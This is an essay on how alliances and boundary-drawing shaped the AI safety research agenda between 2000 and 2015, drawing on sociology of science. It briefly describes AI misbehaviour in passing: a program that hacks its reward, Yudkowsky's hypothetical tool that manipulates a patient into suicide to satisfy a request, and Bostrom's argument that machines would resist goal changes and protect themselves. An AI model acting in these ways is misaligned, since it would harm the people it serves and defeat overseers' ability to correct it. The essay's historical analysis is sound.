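# How alliances and boundaries have shaped the AI safety research agenda

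## Concepts for studying how a research field sets its agenda

AI safety is research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from AI systems. It began around 2000 among a few people outside mainstream computer science and grew as philosophers, donors, machine-learning researchers, companies and governments joined them. People in and around the field still disagree about how broadly to define it. Two ordinary faults in machine-learning systems illustrate this disagreement.

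Suppose a developer rewards a game-playing program for points, and the program learns to circle the track collecting points without ever finishing the race. Suppose also that an employer trains a program on its past hiring decisions, and the program keeps rejecting the sort of women the firm used to reject. In both cases, someone trained a system on a measurable but poor stand-in for what they wanted. But researchers usually discuss the racing program as a problem of AI alignment and the hiring program as a problem of AI ethics, mostly at different conferences.

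AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its designers or users intend. Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), trace the safety tradition to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worried about existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) turned that worry into five technical problems. One of them is reward hacking, which is what the racing program did.

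AI ethics is the research community concerned with fairness, accountability, transparency and the social harms of AI systems in use. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) traces it to older studies of how algorithms affect society, and says it gained momentum when deployed systems began to do visible, documented harm. The paper also reports a persistent complaint that AI safety's ties to effective altruism made the field ideologically uniform and shut other people out. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good with a given amount of money or effort.

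The two faults have different histories, but that doesn't settle whether they belong in different fields. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend a simple definition, on which a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. Work on the hiring program meets this definition. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think many safety researchers would accept it if they saw it, but in practice people in the field often apply a narrower one. Some restrict safety to catastrophes caused by future systems. Others treat it as a branch of safety engineering, the discipline that identifies hazards in engineered systems and estimates their likelihood. A badly specified reward is one such hazard.

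Some of the sorting is reasonable because, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini concede, plenty of ethics research isn't primarily about reducing harm. It concerns who may legitimately hold power, or what justice requires for people whom a system has already wronged. This explains part of the gap between the two fields, but not the cases that do involve harm, such as a hiring program that deprives people of jobs.

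A research agenda is the set of problems that members of a field consider worth funding, hiring for and publishing on at a given time. Where they draw the field's boundary affects what they read, whom they work with and which of them politicians consult as experts. Most of the concepts needed here come from sociologists of science, who have studied how these boundaries and agendas change.

### Movements within science

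Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, start from an analogy with political protest. They define a scientific/intellectual movement as a collective effort to pursue a research programme "in the face of resistance from others in the scientific or intellectual community". The resistance is essential, so people who study an accepted problem by accepted methods are doing ordinary research, however well they organise. A movement has a more or less coherent programme, and its members act together to promote it. It is political, even if its members have no interest in elections, because its success would redistribute attention, posts and money. It is also temporary, and either fades or settles into a school, a subfield or a discipline.

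One of Frickel and Gross's four propositions about when movements emerge and succeed is that a movement is more likely to appear when high-status intellectuals have complaints against the central tendencies of their day. Their complaints make them ready to mobilise, and their status helps them to act, since a famous professor can survive a quarrel that would end a junior researcher's career. AI safety doesn't fit this proposition well, because its first advocates had little academic standing. An account of its emergence therefore has to explain how people with standing came to share the complaint.

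Movements also do better when conditions give them access to resources such as research funding, jobs, prestige, and scarce equipment or data. They do better, too, with more places where members can have sustained contact with possible recruits, such as laboratories, conferences, research retreats and university departments. Frickel and Gross call these places "micromobilization contexts". AI safety had some less usual ones, including online forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. Ahmed and colleagues observed the community in these settings and found close networks and a shared jargon, according to the summary of their ethnography in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026).

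The remaining proposition is that a movement's success depends on framing, which means presenting an idea so that it fits the existing concerns of the people the movement wants to recruit. Framing includes telling potential members what kind of intellectual they would be if they joined, and often presenting distinguished earlier thinkers as the movement's forerunners.

Frickel and Gross drew their propositions from case studies, some of them of movements that failed, and the propositions are not tested laws. Muehlhauser called them "merely a starting point" in *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, a 2014 interview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organisation. The blog essay *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* objects even to the phrase "general theory", arguing that Frickel and Gross list conditions that help or hinder movements but say little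 about how particular institutions and networks brought about particular changes. The objection is fair. A historian can use the propositions to decide what to investigate (who complained, who paid, where recruits met members, how members pitched the idea), but not to determine which of these mattered most in a given year.

Frickel told Muehlhauser that good ideas are necessary, but that the ideas that win are those whose champions build networks and alliances. If so, it makes sense to ask what those champions give up to gain allies.

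### Boundary-work

Alliances have a counterpart in exclusion, whose standard account is older. Philosophers had long looked for a criterion that separates science from everything else, such as Karl Popper's criterion that scientific theories can in principle be refuted. Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, instead asked how scientists draw the line in practice and what they gain by drawing it there. Gieryn uses "boundary-work" for the way scientists attribute selected characteristics to science to mark some people or problems as inside it and others as outside.

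Scientists can use boundary-work to extend their authority into areas that others control. John Tyndall, a physicist who lectured at the Royal Institution in Victorian London, wanted public money and school places for science. He had to compete with the churches, which influenced education and public opinion, and with engineers, who had built the railways and telegraphs, apparently without much help from physicists. He described science as practical and empirical when distinguishing it from religion, because it checked theories against observable facts, but as theoretical and pure, with a value beyond its practical uses, when distinguishing it from engineering. For example, he told a Glasgow audience in 1876 that brewers had learned by long experience the conditions of success but not the reasons for it.

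By 1914 the British state was spending £2 million a year on civil research, 3.6 per cent of all civil expenditure. Gieryn says only that Tyndall's rhetoric "seems" to have helped. This caution is right, because Tyndall had died two decades earlier and much else had changed since.

Scientists also use boundary-work to expel rivals who also call themselves scientists. In early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, phrenologists, who judged character from the shape of the skull, were considered legitimate scientists until at least 1820. The city's anatomists and their supporters argued that phrenologists had religious and political ambitions, that their theories were too vague to refute, and that they appealed to popular opinion instead of to experts. George Combe, the leading local phrenologist, replied that the experts could hardly judge phrenology fairly when most of them had already announced their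 contempt for it.

A field's members can adopt a problem and still exclude the people who raised it, as happened to Combe. Edinburgh University refused him its chair of logic, and the Edinburgh School of Arts would not let phrenologists use its lecture halls. The Royal Society of Edinburgh rarely admitted their questions to debate, and Combe could not form a phrenological section in the British Association for the Advancement of Science. Meanwhile, physiological psychologists took over selected ideas from Franz Joseph Gall, phrenology's founder, without letting Combe into their field.

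The third use is to protect autonomy. In 1982, officials in the Reagan administration feared that the Soviet military was profiting from open American research and proposed restricting its circulation. A National Academy of Sciences panel responded by drawing a sharp line between basic and applied science. It argued that universities produce basic knowledge, that the leaks came from sources such as equipment sales and espionage, and that the government should therefore leave university research unrestricted. The same panel blurred that line when it discussed funding, reminding legislators that basic research is essential to technological progress and that federal support for it had levelled off.

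Gieryn doesn't treat Tyndall's differing descriptions of science as cynical. Science is both empirical and theoretical, both pure and applied, so each description was true, but scientists' interests influence which true description they choose. Gieryn expected scientists in different disciplines and specialties to argue with each other in the same way, and this part of his account applies to AI. A researcher who says that hiring discrimination "isn't really a safety problem", or that extinction isn't a serious research topic, may be sincere and may also be defending a budget.

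### Cooperation without agreement

Boundary-work explains how groups separate, but it explains less well how groups with different aims cooperate. Star and Griesemer (1989) studied a successful case of such cooperation in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*. Annie Alexander, an amateur naturalist with a Hawaiian shipping and sugar fortune, founded the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at Berkeley in 1908 and made the zoologist Joseph Grinnell its first director. Grinnell wanted evidence about how species form and how the environment shapes evolution. To get it, he needed a patron, university administrators, amateur collectors and hired field hands, few of whom were concerned with those questions.

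The groups never reached a consensus, and according to Star and Griesemer they didn't need one. Grinnell wrote strict rules for collecting and labelling specimens so that scientists could use the birds amateurs collected as data. The groups also shared what Star and Griesemer call boundary objects, which are "plastic enough to adapt to local needs" of each group, yet stable enough for all of them to recognise. A boundary object can be a museum collection, an abstract idea such as a species, a shared outline such as the map of California, or a standard form.

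The phrase "AI safety" is a good candidate for a boundary object. A philosopher can take it to mean "preventing extinction", an engineer "making systems reliable" and a minister "protecting the public", and they can still work together. This vagueness troubles Harding and Kirk-Giannini, but it has probably helped people build coalitions.

Earlier sociologists, including Bruno Latour and Michel Callon, had described scientific entrepreneurs who recruit allies by reinterpreting the allies' concerns to fit their own programme. Star and Griesemer point out that at Berkeley several parties were doing this to one another at once, and each had to respect the others' interests enough to keep them as allies. If safety researchers recast their problem to interest machine-learning researchers, those who join will bring their own view of what makes a good problem, and they will referee the papers.

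### Three channels of influence

An ally can alter an agenda through money, names and legitimacy.

Money is the most visible influence on a field's agenda, since grants and salaries decide who can work on a problem full time. Influence over funding can also be indirect. *Whose Safety?* (2026) argues that the safety frameworks published by leading AI companies determine which evaluations get built, and that these evaluations shape which research is fundable and publishable. If so, companies can influence research without giving grants. The argument is plausible, but only evidence about particular grants and papers could establish it.

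A problem's name affects who sees it as theirs to solve and what they would count as solving it. Roytburg and Miller observe that researchers often treat "alignment" as a formal property to verify, using benchmarks and staged attacks on the system in place of judgements about values. Critics call one result "safetywashing", which means presenting ordinary improvements in capability as progress in safety. A researcher who called the same problem "accountability" would probably look for different evidence.

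Combe lacked legitimacy, which consists of venues, positions and the approval of peer reviewers. A field can have plenty of money but little legitimacy. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) reported that AI safety still had no independent conference, though workshops on it were held regularly at the big machine-learning meetings. By 2026, Bo and colleagues could recruit most of their subjects through the annual conference of the International Association for Safe & Ethical AI, which draws researchers from both camps.

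A field also treats some methods as more legitimate than others, which affects how it judges problems. If reviewers distrust interviews, for example, they will see a problem that needs interviews as a weak one. Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers and interviewed 17 about research that collects data directly from people, through experiments, interviews or fieldwork. Nearly everyone agreed that such research was valuable, though technical researchers tended to value it less than the others did. Many participants reported friction with mentors or institutions over doing it. The sample leaned towards people who attend a mixed conference, so the wider field may well be less friendly to this kind of research.

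These channels can work against each other. *Scientific-intellectual movements in the post-truth age* (Veigl, Vasilyeva and Müller, 2025) applies Frickel and Gross's theory to a group of biologists and philosophers who want evolutionary theory to give organisms and their environments a larger role beside genes. The group calls its programme the Extended Evolutionary Synthesis. Around 2016 its leading members won $7.5 million from the John Templeton Foundation, a philanthropy interested in bringing science and religion closer together. The grant paid for coordinated research and made the group much more visible. But critics accused the group of taking money from a dubious source, because the foundation had once supported researchers who became prominent advocates of intelligent design, the doctrine that life needed a divine designer. Members felt that these attacks, along with harsher charges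 of being unscientific, made it harder to attract younger researchers.

### Testing for influence

A change of agenda after an alliance is weak evidence that the alliance caused it, because researchers may have taken up new problems only because new systems had them. To separate these explanations, it helps to ask whether the agenda changed after the alliance formed, whether it moved toward the ally's priorities, and whether technical progress alone would have produced the same change.

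The biologists are a decent test case. Their research changed after the grant, since they could now test their main claims in a coordinated way, but it is much less clear whether it moved in Templeton's direction. The biologist Jerry Coyne, a prominent critic, accused them of promoting "the Templeton agenda", but they had set out their programme at a meeting in 2008 and in a book in 2010, years before the money came. Technical progress was also already in their favour. The Human Genome Project had not explained health and illness through genes alone, as some had hoped, and fields such as epigenetics, which studies changes in how genes work that leave their sequence intact, were independently gaining credibility and funds. On this evidence, the foundation enlarged the programme, but the case that it steered the programme is weak.

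In AI, the influence of allies is harder to separate from the influence of technology, because the two tend to arrive together. A company that builds a powerful system gives researchers something new to study and often pays them to study it. Donors also choose people who already agree with them, so a grantee's work may match a donor's wishes even if the donor didn't change it. The most informative comparisons are therefore between cases with the same technology but different allies, or between periods when a problem's name or standing changed but the systems stayed much the same. The racing program and the hiring program come close to the first kind of comparison. Both are products of ordinary machine learning, so progress in machine learning can't by itself explain why one became a topic in alignment and the other a topic in ethics.

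## 2000 to 2014: from transhumanism to philosophy and effective altruism

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to extend human abilities and lifespan far beyond present limits. In the 1990s, transhumanists argued mostly on email lists, notably one run by a group called the Extropians. They discussed life extension, copying minds into computers, and the "singularity", a hypothetical time when machines smarter than people design still smarter machines and change becomes too fast to predict. Bostrom and Yudkowsky both posted there, and Yudkowsky later started his own list. Astral Codex Ten's *Practically-A-Book Review* affectionately calls early AI safety the hobbyhorse of "a few weird transhumanists", which is roughly accurate.

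Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The institute has used that name, or MIRI for short, since 2013. The founders at first wanted to bring about superhuman AI quickly. Yudkowsky only later came to think that such a machine would probably be fatal unless its makers first solved a hard problem. The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) simplifies this history by dating the warnings to the founding itself.

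The institute depended on donations from individuals. When Holden Karnofsky (2011), a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, interviewed its staff, they named the technology investor Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype, as its biggest endorsers. It's doubtful that research on dangerous AI was every backer's main reason for giving. Karnofsky had watched Thiel speak at the Singularity Summit, the institute's annual conference, and thought Thiel wanted to speed up innovation in general, which is hard to reconcile with a belief that superhuman AI will be catastrophic by default. Tallinn's views were much closer to the institute's, but he also wanted practical tools. In an exchange that GiveWell (2011) published, he hoped for "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut an AI down if it began to misbehave.

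### Friendly AI

Yudkowsky called the problem "Friendly AI". The argument was that someone would eventually build a machine far better than people at every relevant kind of thinking. The machine would act to maximize a utility function, a rule that scores possible states of the world, and people would be unable to stop it. Most possible utility functions leave out nearly everything people care about, so unless the builders took great care, the machine would use up the carbon, oxygen and space that people need, even without malice.

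The institute expected the machine to become powerful by rewriting its own code, so the researchers had to choose good goals and also make sure those goals survived every rewrite. This second problem led them to mathematical logic.

Suppose an agent acts only after proving, in some formal system T, that the action is safe. It considers replacing itself with a successor that follows the same rule. It can't foresee everything the successor will do, so it has to show that the successor will do only what T proves safe, and that whatever T proves safe is safe. The agent can't prove the second claim in T. By Löb's theorem, if T is consistent and strong enough for arithmetic, it can prove "if T proves S, then S" only for statements S that it can already prove. So the agent can't approve even an exact copy of itself in advance. It can approve a successor that reasons in a weaker system, but that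 successor can in turn approve only one that reasons in a still weaker system.

MIRI (2013) presented this "Löbian obstacle" as a good example of the kind of problem it wanted, a worry about Friendly AI stated precisely enough for researchers to work on as mathematics. In November 2012, Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Barasz had spent a week in Berkeley working on a related problem. They found a way for a system to assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities, with an error that could be made as small as desired but not zero.

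The institute's online audience had similar tastes. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, listed over 50 pieces of original research from the discussion site Less Wrong, in fields such as philosophy, decision theory and mathematical logic. Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given its beliefs and goals. It mattered here because flaws in how a superhuman machine makes choices could be dangerous. For example, an agent that gives in to blackmail invites blackmail. All four research associates the institute appointed in late 2012 had studied mathematics.

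Muehlhauser openly said that recruitment had influenced the choice of problems. In October 2013 he and Yudkowsky discussed strategy with Karnofsky and two young scientists, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei. In the transcript, which MIRI (2014) published, Muehlhauser said that technical work attracted very intelligent people more easily than strategy work did, and interested academics more. He had already told supporters, in *Greetings from The Executive Director*, that the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers commented on the draft of the institute's first mathematical result within hours. Its work on philosophy and forecasting had never drawn such attention. MIRI's *2013 in Review* reports that 227 people made serious applications to attend its workshops between June and December 2013. Twenty-three of them attended one that year, and about half of those had previously had little contact with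 the institute.

Steinhardt, a computer science student at Stanford, doubted that mathematicians had the best skills for the job. Amodei, then a biophysicist and later the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, asked about machine learning. He wanted to know whether it would be unsafe to put a vision system as good as the human visual cortex inside a Friendly AI if Google had built it using statistical methods that nobody fully understood. Yudkowsky was fairly relaxed about that, but he worried about the parts of a system that choose actions, above all those that choose changes to the system itself.

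The institute turned to logic in 2013, just as neural networks were becoming good at recognizing images and speech, so its agenda wasn't simply following the technology. Its leaders had considered machine learning, and Muehlhauser thought that the quickest route to human-level AI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning" and other narrow methods. But he and Yudkowsky believed that developers would have to design for safety from the start, and Yudkowsky had little hope of handing useful results to somebody else's project at the last minute. This was a real argument for the mathematical work, and it also suited the people the institute could recruit.

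### The AAAI panel

By then, mainstream computer scientists had considered such worries and mostly dismissed them. In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), convened a panel of leading AI researchers on the field's long-term future. AAAI asked the panel to examine "the myths and potential realities of anxieties" about that future.

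Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported that the panel was sceptical of an "intelligence explosion", a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control. They attributed such ideas to lay people, futurists and science-fiction writers. The subgroup that considered these concerns suggested telling the public about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and redirecting attention to practical, shorter-term challenges.

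This is fairly pure boundary-work in Gieryn's sense, because Horvitz and Selman contrasted experts with outsiders and mentioned "the overall comfort of scientists in this realm" without giving reasons for it. They did explain why they felt no urgency. The panel had met at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had discussed the hazards of recombinant DNA in 1975. The biologists had faced a sudden new power to alter genes, whereas AI researchers were openly a little disappointed by their own field's progress.

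The panel still took up part of the problem the outsiders had raised. Its members wanted research on how to verify the range of behaviour of complex systems, and some wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion". Most of their other suggestions concerned more immediate problems, such as privacy, criminal uses of AI, systems that can explain their reasoning, and legal liability when an autonomous system does costly damage. The outsiders fared much as Combe, the Edinburgh phrenologist, had.

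About five years later Selman, in a set of slides titled *Intelligence Explosion*, recalled that the warnings "came from outside AI" and had seemed alarmist. By then a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds. Selman attributed this mainly to machine perception starting to work after more than fifty years, and also mentioned commercial interest on a new scale. This is decent evidence for the rival explanation, at least for legitimacy, because Selman credited progress in AI systems and did not mention better arguments from the Singularity Institute. Horvitz, meanwhile, built on the panel. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) traces the long-running Stanford project of that name to the panel's work.

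### Leaving the Singularity behind

The institute began to break with its origins by selling the Singularity Summit. Singularity University (2012), a Californian organisation that taught courses on fast-moving technologies, announced the purchase on 6 December 2012. The buyer wanted to avoid confusion between two similar brands, so the institute agreed to change its name. The institute had also handed its training in rational thinking to a new body, the Center for Applied Rationality. Muehlhauser told supporters that after twelve years spent largely on movement-building, it was time to say "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research".

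The new name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, followed in January 2013. Besides the agreement with the buyer, MIRI (2013) gave reasons related to recruitment. In its market research, researchers had said they might feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded narrow or "partisan". They also recommended a general name because an organisation's work can change. The institute compared its choice to those of the Santa Fe Institute and the Stanford AI Laboratory. One supporter, in the discussion of *Singularity Institute is now Machine Intelligence*, thought the word "Singularity" had largely lost its meaning.

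The contract forced the change of name, and the institute expected to keep co-producing some later Summits and said its mission was the same, so it would be too simple to call this a planned break with transhumanism. But the sale did change the agenda, because most of the proceeds went into a fund reserved for a Friendly AI team. Money from a conference for enthusiasts about the future therefore paid for mathematics. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates better relations with AI researchers and effective altruists to the same years, under Muehlhauser.

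### Karnofsky's critique

Effective altruists had money to direct and were used to asking charities hard questions. Karnofsky wrote for GiveWell (2010) that the risks of AI deserved serious discussion and that it was a shame so many people laughed them off, but that the institute was not a strong opportunity for donors. In 2012 he explained why at length on Less Wrong, where the institute's supporters would see it.

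Karnofsky first supposed that the institute had built what it believed was a Friendly AI, and that a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the proof that its goals were safe. He still put the chance of disaster at over 90 per cent if anyone switched it on. He argued that cryptographers have studied security proofs for decades and still find some that are wrong or that prove the wrong thing, and that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them in small steps.

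Karnofsky also thought the institute had ignored a safer design, which he called a tool. A tool calculates which action would maximise some quantity and reports the result, while an agent makes the same calculation and carries out the action. Google Maps, for example, displays the best route, and the driver decides whether to take it. Since nearly all existing software could run as a tool, he saw no reason to assume that advanced AI would have to be an agent. He found the institute's whole scenario too specific, because specialised programs might change the world so much before advanced AI arrived that any theory of Friendliness written in 2012 would be useless.

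Karnofsky's other objections concerned the organisation. It published little, and its people seemed to believe, without much evidence, that they were unusually rational. A thief had taken about $119,000 in 2009, when its budget was about $541,000. The institute also had few impressive endorsements, which he thought damning given the size of its claims. Some supporters told him that even a tiny chance of saving humanity justified a donation. He rejected this reasoning and pointed out that the institute's leaders did too. He concluded that withholding money would probably do more for the institute's mission than giving it.

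Yudkowsky replied that a tool that plans at a superhuman level must still model the world and the user, search an enormous range of plans and choose what to show, and that each of those steps can go wrong. If a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, for example, a program that looks for the answer that will lead to that result might report that death is certain and near, leading the patient to commit suicide. The disease would then be gone, and treatment would have cost nothing. Specialists in Friendly AI would therefore have to solve many of the same problems for a tool as for an agent. He also argued that most software doesn't leave decisions to the user as Google Maps does. Cars adjust their own fuel mix, and trading programs place orders without human approval.

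A systems administrator made the point more simply in the comments under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. Once he had a program that answered a question reliably, he let it act on the answer so that he could do other work. The first widely used chatbots were much like what Karnofsky had pictured, answering questions without pursuing goals of their own. Companies then turned them into agents, as the administrator would have predicted.

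Muehlhauser accepted most of the criticism of how competently the institute had been managed. He recalled that when he became director and called its advisers, most said nobody from the institute had ever asked for their advice.

### Academic standing

The lack of endorsements was harder to fix, and the institute did not fix it alone. Bostrom ran the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which could publish with the university's press, hire postdoctoral researchers and get a hearing from officials. He thought it useful to have one organisation inside a university and one outside, because the outside one could hire people with odd backgrounds. In Cambridge, the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Tallinn set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. CNET's headline in November 2012, "Killer robots? Cambridge brains to assess AI risk", still used a silly image of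 the subject but now linked it to Cambridge academics.

In 2014 Bostrom published *Superintelligence* with Oxford University Press. Its argument rests mainly on two claims. The first is that intelligence and goals are largely independent, so a very capable machine could pursue almost any goal. The second is that machines with many different goals would have the same reasons to protect themselves, keep their goals unchanged and acquire resources. Bostrom then asked how the makers of such a machine could keep it from harming them, and divided the answers into limiting what it can do and shaping its goals.

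Little of this was new to readers of Less Wrong. Karnofsky describes the book's reception in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, which he wrote for Open Philanthropy in 2016 while leading the foundation's work. He had skimmed the book before it came out and thought its message very similar to MIRI's, though clearer and more careful. He expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. Instead, public figures praised it, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, agreed that there was a "value alignment problem".

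The episode is about as close as this period comes to a controlled comparison. Nearly the same argument did far better when it came from an Oxford philosopher and a university press than it had from a small institute with "Singularity" in its name. Bostrom wrote it more carefully, and the technology had advanced by 2014, so academic standing doesn't explain the whole difference. But it helps explain how a movement that began without the high-status members Frickel and Gross would expect acquired some, and why philosophers and an astronomer joined before computer scientists did.

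Karnofsky changed his mind in a similar way. In 2012 he assumed that if an issue mattered, some community of experts would understand it, and that the experts' silence meant they had good counterarguments. After he moved to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked on AI. He gathered that many of their colleagues had no particular counterargument, but were uninterested or afraid of looking unserious. Nobody he read after *Superintelligence* used his distinction between tools and agents. A conference in Puerto Rico in early 2015 settled the matter for him. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) concluded that no existing field had the relevant expertise.

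He also had technical reasons. Deep learning made it look harder to see inside a system, and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward, made agents look easier to build than tools. Allies and technology both influenced him, but he said the most important factor was the change in how he interpreted the experts' silence. His new view affected funding, and by July 2022 Open Philanthropy had given MIRI over $14.7 million.

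### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

Thinking a problem real is not enough reason for an effective altruist to fund it. Karnofsky's foundation also asked about "importance, neglectedness and tractability", which other effective altruists call scale, neglectedness and tractability. In its usual formal version the test estimates the good that an extra dollar does by multiplying three quantities:

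- scale: the good done per percentage point of the problem solved;
- tractability: the percentage points solved per 1 per cent increase in spending;
- neglectedness: the percentage increase in spending that an extra dollar brings about.

The percentages cancel, leaving good done per dollar. Suppose a donor has $100,000 and is comparing two invented problems. Solving either one completely would save a million lives, and raising total spending on either by 1 per cent would solve 0.1 per cent of it. They differ only in how much other people already spend on them.

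| | Crowded problem | Neglected problem |
|---|---|---|
| Existing spending | $100 million | $1 million |
| Increase from the $100,000 gift | 0.1% | 10% |
| Share of the problem solved | 0.01% | 1% |
| Lives saved | 100 | 10,000 |

The gift does a hundred times as much good when spent on a problem that fewer people have funded. Even if the crowded problem were ten times larger, the gift would still do ten times as much good when spent on the neglected one.

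So the test directs donors away from problems that other groups already work on, however serious those problems are. The AAAI panel's list, for example, included privacy, where Horvitz and Selman noted that AI researchers had already done valuable work, and liability, which lawyers could work on. Hardly anyone was paid to work on the goals of superhuman machines. A donor could use the test to choose that last problem without believing that privacy matters less.

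How neglected a problem looks depends on how the donor defines it. In 2012, "keeping superhuman machines under control" had almost no funding, while "making software do what people want" had a great deal. A wider definition raises the scale of the problem as well as the spending on it, so the score need not fall, but donors looking for what nobody else is doing will tend to notice the narrow version. The test probably also gave people seeking these donors' money a reason to stress how their work differed from everyone else's.

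The arithmetic depends on diminishing returns, the idea that early money buys the best opportunities. But some problems are neglected because they are hopeless or imaginary, and Karnofsky had inferred something like that in 2012 from the experts' lack of interest. A hopeless problem should score near zero on tractability, but nobody had data with which to estimate tractability for superhuman AI. Rao (2026), in *EA Safety*, makes a related but more general complaint that the movement's members readily put numbers on their uncertainty within a model but much less readily doubt the model itself, including its assumptions about who is entitled to set the priorities.

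A cause also scores lower on this test as it attracts more attention and money. After *Superintelligence*, the Puerto Rico conference and a large gift from the entrepreneur Elon Musk, Karnofsky worried that AI risk was "no longer neglected". By 2016 he had decided that work on it was still an outstanding opportunity, partly because he had come to expect powerful AI sooner.

### From "Friendly AI" to "alignment"

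The name of the problem changed as its audience changed. "Friendly AI" was Yudkowsky's term, and it suited people who already pictured the machine as a powerful being with its own character, but it put others off. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *MIRI posts its technical research agenda* recalled finding "friendly" and "unfriendly" silly and anthropomorphic, which had made the scenarios seem implausible.

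Bostrom's book popularised "the control problem", a phrase that avoids the idea of a friendly machine but still presents the machine as something to restrain. Steinhardt wanted a framing closer to ordinary engineering. In a conversation that MIRI (2014) summarised, he said that to interest other researchers he would point to badly engineered systems and society's growing reliance on autonomous ones, and ask how to avoid unacceptable software errors. Muehlhauser had already drafted something similar, titled "Trustworthy autonomous programs", but some people weren't excited by the framing. The term for the stakes wasn't settled either. In Open Philanthropy's *01-16-2014 conversation on existential risk* (2014), Karnofsky, whose money MIRI hoped for, told Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser that he preferred to speak of global catastrophic risks.

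The phrase "value alignment" came from Russell, as Yudkowsky later acknowledged. Responding to a debate about *Superintelligence* in 2014, Russell urged AI researchers to aim for intelligence that is provably aligned with human values, rather than for intelligence alone. This put the problem in terms familiar to his colleagues, who build systems that optimise an objective, which can fail to match what people want. It's hard to establish who first shortened the phrase to "alignment", but MIRI was certainly among the early users, since it wrote of designing "aligned" smarter-than-human systems in its technical agenda, published around the end of 2014.

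The agenda itself had changed much less than the vocabulary. MIRI's researchers were still working on logic, decision theory, agents that reason about themselves, and how a machine could learn what people value. But the new name changed who could join in. A machine-learning researcher with no opinion about superintelligence can ask whether a program's objective matches its user's wishes, even for a program that already exists. In this respect, "alignment" is a better boundary object than "Friendly AI" was. The older term remained in use for a while, but it was no longer credited to the same source. Selman's slides recommend "Friendly AI by design" and put Russell's name after it.

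### The Frickel interview

People at MIRI knew that they were trying to change a field, and they read the sociology of how others had done it. In July 2014 Muehlhauser published the interview with Scott Frickel about the four propositions on when intellectual movements succeed. Muehlhauser had already taken several of the recommended steps. The market research on the institute's name and the turn to mathematics both came at least a year earlier, so the interview can't have inspired them, but it shows that he was studying such methods in their own right.

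Muehlhauser asked Frickel who, apart from other sociologists, might eventually use this research. By Muehlhauser's account, Frickel replied that the theory was "something like a recipe", still under development, for organising experts to change the intellectual landscape. He thought its most obvious users would be academics who wanted to change the direction of research in their own field. He gave climate science as an example of good ideas that lacked organised champions, since its researchers had good data and a good theory but lost ground to opponents who organised first.

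## 2015 to 2017: recasting the problem for machine-learning researchers

By the end of 2014, the people worried about superhuman AI had won over some philosophers and donors, but few of the researchers who build AI systems. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, had founded the Future of Life Institute, a Boston charity, earlier that year with Jaan Tallinn and several others. To reach AI researchers, the institute invited them and the people worried about superhuman AI to a conference in Puerto Rico from 2 to 5 January 2015.

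### The Puerto Rico conference

The institute found hosts whom AI researchers would trust. The committee listed in the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) included Stuart Russell, Google's research director Peter Norvig, and the three founders of DeepMind, a London AI company that Google had bought a year earlier. Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, who had chaired the sceptical AAAI panel, also served on it.

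The guests included Tom Mitchell, the first head of Carnegie Mellon's machine-learning department, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Bostrom, Yudkowsky, several of Yudkowsky's MIRI colleagues, economists, lawyers and Google's general counsel also came. The biographies in the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015) also list a member of the effective altruism movement and a former president of Singularity University.

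The programme started with the economy and moved on to how and when people might create human-level AI. The guests did not reach "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" until late on the second full day. Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Elon Musk spoke at this three-hour session. The organisers had asked people to save questions about machines' goals for it, and one question on the programme was whether "friendly AI" was possible. The last morning covered law and ethics, including liability for self-driving cars and autonomous weapons, but no session was about discrimination by algorithms.

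The institute admitted no journalists to the conference, and guests needed permission to share one another's remarks. A Less Wrong post, *Slides online from The Future of AI*, noted that the conference wasn't announced until it was over. This privacy probably helped AI researchers who feared looking unserious to discuss the subject without risking sensational press coverage. Open Philanthropy, whose staff attended, thought the conference led many prominent people with no earlier record of interest to take the issue more seriously.

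### The open letter

Within days, the institute published an open letter titled *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). Its signatories agreed that AI was progressing steadily, that its benefits could be huge, and that researchers should learn how to gain them "while avoiding potential pitfalls". They recommended research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial", explaining that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do".

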